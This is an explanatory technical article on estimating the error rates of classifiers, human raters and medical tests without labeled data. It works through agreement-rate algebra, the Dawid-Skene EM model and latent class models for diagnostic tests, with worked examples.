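# Estimating the accuracy of self-training learners without labeled data

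## How agreement can stand in for labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example by deciding whether a phrase names a city. Developers normally measure its accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs for which people have recorded the correct answer, or true label. Its error rate is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the true label. Self-training makes this measurement hard. A self-training learner starts from a small set of labeled examples, assigns its own labels, called pseudo-labels, to new inputs, and then learns from them as though they were correct.

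The few true labels at the start are of little use for testing. The learner has usually trained on them already, and any that its developers hold back are too few to measure accuracy reliably. A classifier that errs on 10% of all inputs will still classify 12 out of 12 test examples correctly more than a quarter of the time. Pseudo-labels can't replace true labels, because a learner tested against its own answers always gets a perfect score. People can label a new sample each time they want to measure accuracy, but self-training was meant to spare them most of that work, and the measurement goes out of date as the learner retrains.

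The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which a group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, had this problem on a large scale. It read web pages around the clock and collected simple beliefs, such as that a certain noun phrase names a river. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that NELL gathered over 242,000 beliefs in its first 67 days, starting from 10 to 15 examples for each category. Several components judged the same noun phrase using different views, which are separate sets of features describing the same input. One looked at spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city) and another at the surrounding words (a name that follows "mayor of" may also be a city). NELL turned the best-supported proposals into beliefs and retrained the components on them. Carlson and colleagues had people judge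 random samples of the beliefs and estimated that 74% were true.

When a system has several views, a program can measure how often its classifiers agree without human help. The agreement rate of two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they give the same output. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) describes how to estimate error rates from agreement rates, with NELL as one of its two test cases. The result is a label-free estimate, meaning an estimate of accuracy that uses no correct answers.

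### What two classifiers reveal

Take two classifiers that answer yes or no. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for their error rates, $e_{12}$ for the chance that both err on the same input, and $a_{12}$ for their agreement rate. With only two possible answers there is only one way to be wrong, so the classifiers agree in exactly two situations: both are wrong, or both are right. The first has probability $e_{12}$. For the second, note that at least one of them errs with probability $e_1 + e_2 - e_{12}$ (adding the two error rates counts the joint errors twice), so both are right with probability $1 - e_1 - e_2 + e_{12}$. Adding the two situations gives

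$$a_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}.$$

This identity holds for any two yes-or-no classifiers, however they were produced. Because the joint error rate cannot be negative, two classifiers that disagree on 26% of inputs must have error rates that add up to at least 26%. High agreement does not show that the classifiers are accurate, since a high $a_{12}$ can come from small error rates or from a large $e_{12}$, and we cannot tell which from the outputs alone.

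Going further requires an assumption about $e_{12}$. The simplest is that the classifiers make independent errors, so the chance that they err together is the product of their error rates, $e_{12} = e_1 e_2$. Carlson and colleagues aimed for something close to this in NELL. One of their design principles is that components should make uncorrelated errors, because the chance of a joint mistake is then the product of several small numbers. They wanted to keep false beliefs out, but the same property, if a system has it, also makes its error rates measurable.

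Put $e_1 e_2$ in place of $e_{12}$, double both sides and subtract 1. The right-hand side then factors:

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2).$$

The quantity $1 - 2e$ is a classifier's accuracy minus its error rate. It equals 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong. The observable number on the left is the product of two such quantities, and different pairs of factors can give the same product. For example, an agreement rate of 0.74 fits error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but also 0 and 0.26. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The error rates of two classifiers are not identifiable from their agreement rate, even if their errors are independent.

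### Three classifiers, three equations

A third classifier adds one unknown error rate and two new agreement rates, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Write $u_i$ for $1 - 2e_i$ and $b_{ij}$ for $2a_{ij} - 1$. Then

$$b_{12} = u_1 u_2, \qquad b_{13} = u_1 u_3, \qquad b_{23} = u_2 u_3.$$

Multiply the first two equations and divide by the third. Everything cancels except $u_1^2$, so

$$u_1^2 = \frac{b_{12}\, b_{13}}{b_{23}}, \qquad e_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{b_{12}\, b_{13}}{b_{23}}}\right),$$

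and the other two error rates follow in the same way. This is the solution that Platanios and colleagues give, in slightly different notation.

Suppose three classifiers have true error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first two are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so they agree on 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.66 for the first and third, and 0.62 for the second and third. These three agreement rates are enough to recover the error rates exactly, without any labels. Doubling each and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first classifier, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so its error rate is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The same steps give (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 for the second and (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 for the third.

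Each agreement rate is estimated by counting matches in a finite sample, and the division can magnify small sampling errors. If the count puts the third agreement rate at 0.60 instead of 0.62, the estimate of the first classifier's error rate drops from 10% to about 6%. An error of that size is common with a thousand inputs. The estimates become less stable as classifiers approach chance, because the denominator shrinks toward zero, and the formula breaks down if one of the three is exactly at chance. Unlabeled data is usually plentiful, though, so sampling error is easier to deal with than the method's other difficulties.

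### Where the solution fails

The square root has two signs, and the agreement rates do not determine which is correct. Three classifiers with error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce the same agreement rates as the example above. In general, replacing every error rate $e$ by $1 - e$ turns each $u$ into $-u$ and leaves all the products unchanged. Platanios and colleagues resolve this flip symmetry by requiring every error rate to be below 0.5, which means assuming that each classifier beats chance. It would be enough to know that one of the three does. Flipping only one classifier would change the sign of two products, so the agreement rates already show which classifiers are on the same side of chance.

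The two-class case always requires some such outside knowledge. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, points out that knowledge about the data can work as well as knowledge about the classifiers. In his example of US tax records, people with high incomes are known to be the minority, and only one of the two solutions fits that fact.

With three or more possible answers, the symmetry can disappear because there are several ways to be wrong. If wrong answers scatter evenly, two classifiers that always err on a three-way question will agree only half the time, whereas two that are always right will always agree. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the reliability of language models from their answers alone, proves a result of this kind. Under its model, three conditionally independent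 experts (the term is discussed below) are enough to make the reliabilities identifiable, even if all three do worse than random guessing, as long as none performs exactly at chance. This depends heavily on the even scatter of wrong answers, which fails when several models are drawn to the same one.

That is an example of the second, more serious limit. Three copies of one classifier agree on every input, so every agreement rate is 1, and the formula gives an error rate of zero whether the classifier is right 99% of the time or 70%. The copies always err together, which is the most extreme violation of the assumption that errors are independent. Weaker dependence distorts the estimate less. Classifiers have shared errors when they make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose the first two classifiers in the worked example err together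 on 6% of inputs instead of 2%, with all three error rates unchanged.

| Case | True error rates | Agreement rates (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Label-free estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
| All three flipped | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 share errors | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.82, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.04, 0.15, 0.33 |
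| Three copies | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The estimated accuracy is now too high for the two classifiers that share errors and too low for the third, whose behavior has not changed. All three estimates are still plausible numbers. Counting how often all three classifiers agree does not help. At least two of three yes-or-no answers always match, so the three-way agreement rate equals half of $a_{12} + a_{13} + a_{23} - 1$, whatever the errors look like. That leaves three equations for three unknowns, with no further equation to check the estimates.

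The formula sometimes returns an impossible result, such as a negative error rate or the square root of a negative number. Platanios and colleagues got some estimates outside the range from 0 to 0.5 when they applied it to three NELL classifiers, which is why most of their paper concerns an estimator that allows dependent errors. An impossible result from a large sample shows that the assumption of independent errors is wrong, but dependent errors can also produce plausible results. Adding a fourth classifier makes the check somewhat stronger, because there are then six agreement rates for four unknown error rates, and the equations can contradict each other. Four copies of one classifier would still pass this check, even though their errors are completely dependent.

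Errors coincide often enough in practice that assuming independence needs to be justified in each case. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 language models gave a different answer from the human reference label on 38, 8 and 4 items of three datasets, whereas multiplying their error rates, as if errors were independent, predicts far fewer than one such item. This can happen even if the models have no flaw in common, because if some items are harder than others, errors will concentrate on the hard ones.

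### Two kinds of independence

Many label-free methods assume conditional independence, which sounds like independent errors but is a different assumption. Two classifiers are conditionally independent if, among inputs with the same true label, one classifier's output carries no information about the other's. This must hold among the cities and, separately, among the non-cities, whereas independence of errors is defined over all inputs together.

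The gap between them is easy to calculate. Let a share $p$ of inputs be cities. Let classifier $i$ err on a share $e_i^{+}$ of the cities and a share $e_i^{-}$ of everything else. Under conditional independence the errors multiply within each class, so

$$e_{12} = p\, e_1^{+} e_2^{+} + (1-p)\, e_1^{-} e_2^{-}.$$

Subtracting the product of the two overall error rates leaves

$$e_{12} - e_1 e_2 = p(1-p)\,(e_1^{+} - e_1^{-})(e_2^{+} - e_2^{-}).$$

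If both classes occur, conditionally independent classifiers make independent errors only when at least one of them errs equally often on both classes. Otherwise, a mistake by one classifier is a clue to the true label, and so to whether the other is also wrong. If both tend to miss cities, for example, an error by one suggests that the input is a city, which makes the other more likely to err too.

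The effect can be large when one class is rare, as it is for most categories in a system like NELL. Suppose 10% of noun phrases are cities, and each of three conditionally independent classifiers misses half of the cities and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. Each classifier has an error rate of 6.8%. Any two of them are both wrong on about 2.5% of inputs, more than five times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and the three-classifier formula gives an error rate of about 4.5%. This estimate is about a third too low, even though the only weakness the classifiers share is a higher error rate on cities than on other noun phrases.

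Corrada-Emmanuel accuses the 2014 paper of this confusion and calls its three-classifier solution incorrect. That seems too strong, because the algebra is sound under the assumption that Platanios and colleagues state, which is about errors over all inputs. But the criticism matters for anyone who justifies the formula by pointing to separate views. Platanios and colleagues describe the features of their NELL classifiers as "somewhat independent given the correct classification label", which supports conditional independence rather than the assumption the formula needs.

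The two assumptions hold together in the model used by *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on weak supervision. In weak supervision, developers write several rough labeling rules, such as searching TV captions for a politician's name, and combine the rules' votes into training labels. The paper codes the two answers as +1 and −1, so the average product of two rules' votes is $2a_{12} - 1$, and it derives the same three equations, solved up to sign. It assumes conditional independence and proves that, in its model, the correctness of one rule is independent of the correctness of another. The proof uses a symmetry between the two labels, which is enough because the formula for the gap gives zero when error rates are equal on both classes.

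Without that symmetry, a method that assumes conditional independence needs more detailed data than agreement rates. The unknowns for three classifiers are the share of inputs in one class and two error rates for each classifier, seven in all. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent and give seven equations. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that for independent classifiers these equations have exactly two solutions, which are mirror images of each other. Agreement rates count "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" as the same pattern, so the method also has to record which answer the classifiers agreed on. It can then estimate how often each classifier errs on each class.

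## Dawid and Skene's 1979 model of raters with unknown error rates

The most widely used method that assumes conditional independence comes from medicine and is much older than NELL. It works for any number of classifiers and classes. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often individual doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the correct entry in a patient's record. In their data, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4. One of them rated every form three times, some weeks apart, so there are seven ratings per patient and 315 in total. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints the full table.

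Dawid and Skene knew neither the patients' true classes nor the doctors' error rates, so they estimated both together. If they had known the true classes, they could have found each doctor's error rate by counting mistakes. Knowing the error rates would have let them work out each patient's probable class by giving more weight to the better doctors.

### The model

In their latent class model, the true class is an unobserved variable that explains the observed ratings. The model has two kinds of unknown parameters. The class frequency $\pi_k$ is the share of patients whose true class is $k$. The confusion matrix of rater $j$ has entries $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$, each the probability that this rater answers $l$ when the true class is $k$. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of correct answers, so the rater's overall error rate is $1 - \sum_k \pi_k \theta^{(j)}_{kk}$.

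Under conditional independence, the probabilities of a patient's ratings multiply once the true class is fixed. Since the class is unknown, the model adds up the result over all classes, weighted by their frequencies. Let $n^{(j)}_{il}$ be the number of times rater $j$ gave patient $i$ the answer $l$. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed ratings, is then

$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \prod_l \left(\theta^{(j)}_{kl}\right)^{n^{(j)}_{il}}.$$

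With four classes and five raters, the model has 3 free class frequencies and 5 × 12 free matrix entries. That leaves 63 numbers to estimate from the anaesthetists' 315 ratings.

### Expectation-maximization

Dawid and Skene look for the frequencies and matrices that maximize $L$. No formula gives them directly, so they use expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing the hidden classes and re-estimating the frequencies and matrices. A common starting point is each class's share of the votes. For example, if five of a patient's seven ratings are 2, the patient starts with a weight of 5/7 on class 2.

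The maximization step treats these weights $q_{ik}$ as fractional patients and counts:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \theta^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\, n^{(j)}_{il}}{\sum_{l'} \sum_i q_{ik}\, n^{(j)}_{il'}},$$

where $I$ is the number of patients. The expectation step then uses Bayes' rule to compute new weights, the posterior probabilities of each patient's true class:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \prod_l \left(\theta^{(j)}_{kl}\right)^{n^{(j)}_{il}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \prod_l \left(\theta^{(j)}_{ml}\right)^{n^{(j)}_{il}}}.$$

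The two steps repeat until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

Here is one round on an invented table, in which three raters say whether each of six patients is fit.

| Patient | A | B | C | Weight on "fit" at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.71 |
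| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | no | no | no | 0 | 0.07 |

The starting weights add up to 3, so the estimated share of fit patients is 3/6. A said yes to patients 1, 2 and 3, whose weights total 7/3 on "fit" and 2/3 on "unfit". Dividing each total by 3 gives A a probability of 7/9 of saying yes to a fit patient and 2/9 of saying yes to an unfit one. The same calculation gives 5/9 and 1/9 for B, and 7/9 and 5/9 for C. B is cautious, and C says yes to more than half of the unfit patients.

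The probability that patient 3 is fit and gets these answers is 1/2 × 7/9 × 4/9 × 7/9, or about 0.134. The probability that patient 3 is unfit and gets them is 1/2 × 2/9 × 8/9 × 5/9, or about 0.055. The new weight is 0.134/(0.134 + 0.055) = 0.71. Patients 2 and 3 both began with two yes votes out of three, but patient 2 now has a much higher weight because a yes from B is stronger evidence than a yes from C.

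### Where the algorithm can go wrong

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but EM may reach a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. The outcome can depend on the starting point, as the invented table shows. After roughly ten more rounds, patient 3's weight falls below one half, and the algorithm eventually classifies only patients 1 and 2 as fit and estimates that B makes no mistakes. If EM instead starts by treating the majority vote as certain, with weights of exactly 1 for the first three patients and 0 for the rest, the weights never change, and it estimates that A makes no mistakes. The likelihoods of the two solutions are 1/16,384 and 1/19,683, so data from six patients provide almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

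The second run gets stuck because an estimated probability of zero can never rise. Once A's estimated chance of passing an unfit patient is zero, every patient A passes gets zero weight on "unfit", so the next estimate is also zero. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) prevents this by keeping each estimate a small distance away from 0 and 1.

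Label switching is a separate problem that more data can't fix. If we renumber the hidden classes and rearrange the frequencies and matrix rows to match, the likelihood stays the same. Four classes have 24 such arrangements, and two classes have two, which is the flip symmetry again. To pick one, Swartz and colleagues require every rater's correct answer to be more probable than any particular wrong answer. Gao and Zhou, who study two classes, require only that the raters' average accuracy exceed one half. Starting from the votes usually leads to the arrangement in which the majority is mostly right, which implicitly assumes the same thing.

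### What the anaesthetists' ratings showed

Small samples push the maximum-likelihood estimates toward 0 and 1. Patient 3 in the real data received four ratings of 2 and three of 1, yet Swartz and colleagues report that the 1979 solution puts the probability of class 2 at 1.00. They refitted the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior probabilities for the unknowns, and got a probability between 0.43 and 0.89 for the same patient, depending on the prior.

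They also disagree with the 1979 solution about patient 36, whom it places in class 4 with a probability of 1.00. Their own fits favor class 3, with probabilities from 0.60 to 0.98, and they suspect that the original algorithm stopped at a local optimum. That may be right, but so few patients belong to the two highest classes that the prior alone could account for the difference.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a Bayesian version of the model to the same ratings. They estimated class frequencies of 38%, 41%, 14% and 8%, and found all five anaesthetists fairly accurate, with most errors only one class away from the truth. The anaesthetists made different kinds of mistakes. The table below gives counts of the ratings by inferred class for the 39 patients in classes 1 and 2.

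| Anaesthetist | Class 1 patients: rated 1 | Class 2 patients: rated 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (three ratings each) | 48 of 54 | 4, 55, 4, 0 |
| 2 | 15 of 18 | 1, 12, 8, 0 |
| 3 | 18 of 18 | 2, 16, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 17 of 18 | 1, 16, 3, 1 |
| 5 | 18 of 18 | 3, 14, 4, 0 |

Anaesthetist 2 tended to assign higher class numbers, rating only one of the 45 patients below the inferred class. Anaesthetist 5 never misjudged a class 1 patient but erred in both directions on class 2.

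These counts are partly circular, because the inferred classes come from the same ratings, and anaesthetist 1 gave three of the seven ratings for each patient. The model treats those three as conditionally independent, as if they came from three different doctors. For patient 12, anaesthetist 1 chose class 2 every time, while the other four chose 3, 3, 4 and 3. Class 2 is still the most probable in Pullin and colleagues' fit, although patient 12 is one of the five patients whose class is least certain. If anaesthetist 1 misread something on that form the same way each time, the model has counted one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

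The model also gives each rater a single matrix for the whole period, so it can't show whether a rater changed over time. Neither Dawid and Skene nor Pullin and colleagues modeled the weeks between anaesthetist 1's sessions. If the published table lists the three ratings in order, this doctor rated eight patients one class higher in the second session than in the first, and one patient lower. In the third session, seven of the eight received their original rating again. This may be chance, but a real shift would also appear in the fitted matrix only as a slightly higher error rate. Detecting drift in a classifier this way requires fitting the model separately to successive batches of data.

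### One error rate per rater

The "one-coin" version of the model replaces each confusion matrix with a single number. Whatever the true class, rater $j$ answers correctly with probability $1 - e_j$ and gives each of the $K - 1$ wrong answers with probability $e_j/(K-1)$. Describing the five anaesthetists then takes 5 numbers instead of 60. In the maximization step, a rater's estimated accuracy is the average posterior probability of the rater's answers.

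In the one-coin version of the model, each rater has the same error rate on every class, so the raters' errors are independent over all inputs. This links the model to the agreement rates of the previous section. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, start their one-coin algorithm from agreement rates between pairs of raters, and with two classes their starting formula is exactly the three-classifier solution. EM then refines the resulting estimates using every rater's answers.

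The one-coin version can't represent a rater like anaesthetist 2, whose mistakes are mostly in one direction. It also makes a class 1 patient as likely to get a wrong rating of 4 as a wrong rating of 2, which does not fit these data.

Pullin and colleagues tested a compromise that allows a separate error rate for each true class but spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. They estimated how well each model would predict the ratings of a patient left out of the fit. The full model scored −234.0 and the compromise −245.7, where higher is better, and the difference of 11.7 had a standard error of 3.2. These scores favor the full model, although their text names the compromise as the preferred one. The simpler versions may still be safer for smaller or sparser data, since estimating each matrix entry requires enough ratings.

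### Guarantees and their conditions

For more than thirty years, researchers used the estimator without a proof that the algorithm finds a good solution. Much of the later interest came from crowdsourcing, in which companies pay many strangers small sums to label data. Gao and Zhou proved that in the one-coin version with two classes, the share of wrong labels falls exponentially as raters are added, provided the algorithm has a suitable start. The rate depends on the average of $(1 - 2e_j)^2$ over the raters, so raters who guess at random contribute nothing, and those who are reliably wrong help as much as those who are reliably right. A majority vote can fail completely when most raters guess, while the estimator identifies the few experts and gives their labels more weight.

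Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantees to full confusion matrices by replacing the vote-based start. They split the raters into three groups and average the answers within each group. From how often the groups' answers coincide, in pairs and in threes, they solve for the three average matrices. They then recover each rater's own matrix by comparing that rater's answers with those of another group. With enough raters and items, a single round of EM from this start gets every label right with high probability. (Their version of EM assumes that all classes are equally frequent.)

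The squared error in each row of an estimated matrix is inversely proportional to the number of items of that class that the rater has labeled, and no method can reduce this error by more than a logarithmic factor. If a class is ten times rarer, the rater therefore has to label ten times as many items in total to reach the same accuracy.

All of this assumes conditional independence. Each group must also, on average, choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and its answers must differ enough between classes to distinguish them all. If they barely do, the proof requires an enormous number of items. That number grows with the inverse 13th power of a measure of how clearly the groups' answers separate the classes, so halving the measure multiplies the number by 8,192. Zhang and colleagues say this requirement on the number of items might be improvable.

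Their experiments suggest that the careful start matters less in practice than in the proof. On five real crowdsourcing datasets, EM's error rate differed by no more than about one percentage point depending on whether it started from their method or from the majority vote. Both versions beat the plain majority vote on all five. On judgments of web search results, for example, they mislabeled about 16% of items, compared with 27% for the majority vote. But these tests only counted wrong labels and did not check whether the estimated confusion matrices matched the workers' real ones, which matters to someone measuring accuracy. Gao and Zhou also warn that the estimator is more sensitive to a wrong model than a majority vote is.

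### Classifiers in place of doctors

The likelihood is the same whether the raters are people or classifiers. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, applied the model to ten classifiers that teams had submitted to a 2011 contest. Each classifier had judged whether 16,758 documents were relevant to a search. Jung and Lease used EM to infer a label for every document, scored each classifier against the inferred labels, and compared these scores with those from 1,000 expert judgments.

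The two sets of accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.91, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because one classifier was far less accurate than the others, at 37% against 53% to 70%, and a single outlier can produce a high correlation on its own. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.69, lower than the 0.79 achieved by a much cruder method. That method picked one classifier at random for each document, treated its answer as the truth, and averaged the scores over many draws. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low, so a method that overstated every accuracy by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1.

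The method did worst on specificity, the share of irrelevant documents that a classifier correctly rejects, where the correlation of scores was 0.54. On average, the classifiers accepted half of the irrelevant documents, and the labels that EM inferred from their outputs marked 37% of those documents as relevant. When several classifiers accept the same irrelevant document, the model treats their agreement as evidence that it is relevant and counts any classifier's correct rejection as an error. Researchers later applied the model to NELL's classifiers, on which it scored poorly, and to panels of language models that act as judges. In medical testing, the same feature of a patient may cause two tests to err, and such shared errors can leave the error rates unidentifiable however many patients take part.

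## Medical tests evaluated without a gold standard

Medical researchers describe the errors of a yes-or-no test with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Subtracting each from 1 gives the false-negative and false-positive rates, so the pair holds the same information as a two-class confusion matrix. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the disease.

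Researchers normally evaluate a test by comparing it with a gold standard, a reference method they assume is always right. Some diseases have no gold standard, and *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives latent tuberculosis infection as an example. Walter and Irwig's 1988 review cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating tests used no well-defined gold standard.

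Treating an imperfect reference test as perfect can make a good test look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The reference is positive for 90 diseased people and 45 healthy ones. A new test that never errs will be positive for only 90 of those 135 people, so its sensitivity will appear to be 67%.

### Two tests in two populations

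Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two tests, neither of which has to be perfect, by giving both to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. The method assumes that the tests are conditionally independent and that each has the same error rates in both populations. Under these assumptions, the likelihood is the one Dawid and Skene used, with a separate class frequency for each population.

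Two tests can produce four patterns of results, whose frequencies add up to 1. One population therefore supplies three independent frequencies, too few to determine five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each test. A second population supplies three more and adds one unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six equations for six unknowns. In general, $R$ tests in $S$ populations give $(2^R - 1)S$ independent frequencies for $2R + S$ unknowns.

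Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the design to people who label data, and their version of the algebra is easy to follow. Write $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$ for the false-positive and false-negative rates of test $h$, and $\pi_g$ for the prevalence in population $g$. Let $J_h = 1 - \alpha_h - \beta_h$, which is how much more often the test is positive in diseased people than in healthy ones. The share of population $g$ that tests positive is

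$$q_{hg} = \alpha_h + J_h \pi_g.$$

Between the two populations, this share changes by $J_h(\pi_2 - \pi_1)$. Let $d$ be the product of the changes for the two tests. Within each population, let $c_g$ be the covariance of the tests, meaning the share of people positive on both minus the product of the two positive shares. Then

$$d = J_1 J_2 (\pi_2 - \pi_1)^2, \qquad c_g = J_1 J_2\, \pi_g (1 - \pi_g), \qquad \frac{c_g}{d} = \frac{\pi_g(1-\pi_g)}{(\pi_2 - \pi_1)^2}.$$

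The last formula holds for both populations, which gives two equations for the two prevalences. These equations have two solutions, related by the flip symmetry. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. The error rates then follow from the positive shares.

If the prevalences are equal, $d$ is zero and the division fails. Both populations then have the same expected frequencies, so the second only adds to the sample size, leaving three equations for five unknowns. Nearly equal prevalences make the estimates unstable for the same reason.

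Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| Population | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

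The Mantoux test was positive for 3.2% of people in the school district and 69.4% in the sanatorium, and the Tine test for 4.1% and 69.9%. From these counts, $c_1$ is 0.024, $c_2$ is 0.186 and $d$ is 0.435. Solving the equations gives a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Mantoux has an estimated false-positive rate of 0.7% and false-negative rate of 3.4%, and Tine has estimated rates of 1.6% and 3.1%.

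Hui and Walter could check part of this result. The sanatorium study included 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture. Among them, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, both within one standard error of the estimates. The check is encouraging, but it does not cover false positives.

No equation is left over to check the estimates, as with three agreement rates for three classifiers. The assumption of conditional independence is also doubtful. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example uses two skin tests.

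### When two tests miss the same patients

Suppose a tenth of infected people react to both skin tests just as uninfected people do. This would violate conditional independence but fit all eight counts in the table exactly as well as Hui and Walter's solution does.

| Quantity | Independent errors | Shared misses | Culture-proven patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantoux false-negative rate | 3.4% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
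| Tine false-negative rate | 3.1% | 12.6% | 3.3% |
| Infected people missed by both tests | 0.1% | 9.9% | – |
| Prevalence in the school district | 2.7% | 3.0% | – |
| Prevalence in the sanatorium | 71.7% | 79.6% | – |

Each population's results are a mixture of two sets of frequencies, one for infected people and one for uninfected people, in proportions set by the prevalence. If some infected people produce the same results as uninfected ones, the mixture is the same as if fewer people were infected. The method then counts them as uninfected, so its false-negative rates are too low. The cultures rule out the shared-miss solution here, because it predicts about 47 Mantoux misses among the 362 patients and there were 11. However, patients with positive cultures may react differently from other infected people.

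Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, credit Vacek with extending Hui and Walter's model to allow for dependence between tests. Each pair of tests adds up to two unknowns, one covariance among diseased people and one among healthy people. With both covariances included, the model for two tests in two populations has eight unknowns but only six independent frequencies from which to estimate them.

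A third population does not solve this. It brings the totals to nine frequencies and nine unknowns, but having enough equations is necessary, not sufficient. Its results are another mixture of the same two sets of frequencies, so they show only its own prevalence and whether the error rates are constant. The data would still fit a hidden group making up a tenth of the infected people as well as no hidden group at all.

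With more tests, researchers can model the dependence between tests, but they have to choose a model. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, warned that this choice affects the estimates and that the data rarely show which model is right. One option is a random-effects model, in which each patient has a hidden trait, such as the number of parasites in the body, that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on every test. Another is a finite mixture model, in which every test is right about some patients and makes independent errors on the others. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) summarize this work in *Latent Class Analysis*. The models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, but it was usually very difficult to tell statistically which model was right with ten or fewer tests, and few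 studies have even ten.

Koukounari and colleagues met the same difficulty in data on 258 Ugandan children tested for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Each child had five test results, two of them from the same microscope method applied to consecutive stool samples. A model with independent errors put the prevalence at 47% and the false-positive rate of a urine dipstick at 20%. The finite mixture model put them at 52% and 12%. Sampling error could explain much of the gap, since the standard errors were 3 to 6 percentage points. The data offer little help in choosing between the models, because the simulated p-values of 0.125 and 0.060 are not strong evidence against either.

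The study also fitted a random-effects model, which agreed almost perfectly with the one that assumed independent tests. That agreement is probably an artifact. Cerullo and colleagues found that, in the code, the hidden trait varied from test to test within a patient, so it could not make the tests depend on each other.

Shared errors do not always cause serious bias. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which ignoring dependence generally caused little bias, even when a hidden factor had a moderate effect on the tests. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If half of all patients have a factor that lowers the sensitivity of both tests from 90% to 70%, both tests miss 5% of patients, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. In the tuberculosis example, the factor is rarer but reduces sensitivity to almost zero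 in the people who have it. Cerullo and colleagues, however, found that the independence model did badly under most of the dependent structures they simulated. The disagreement is probably about how strong dependence tends to be, which researchers have to judge for each set of tests.

### More tests, prior knowledge and a few true labels

Adding tests helps only if there are enough of them. Four tests in one population give 15 free frequencies, but a model that allows every pair of tests to depend on each other in both classes has 21 unknowns. With five tests, both numbers are 31. Researchers can use fewer tests if they allow only some pairs to depend on each other, meaning that they share errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* does this for four algorithms that identify pneumonia cases. It starts with a model in which all four are independent,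 then lets the algorithm based on codes share errors with two of the others.

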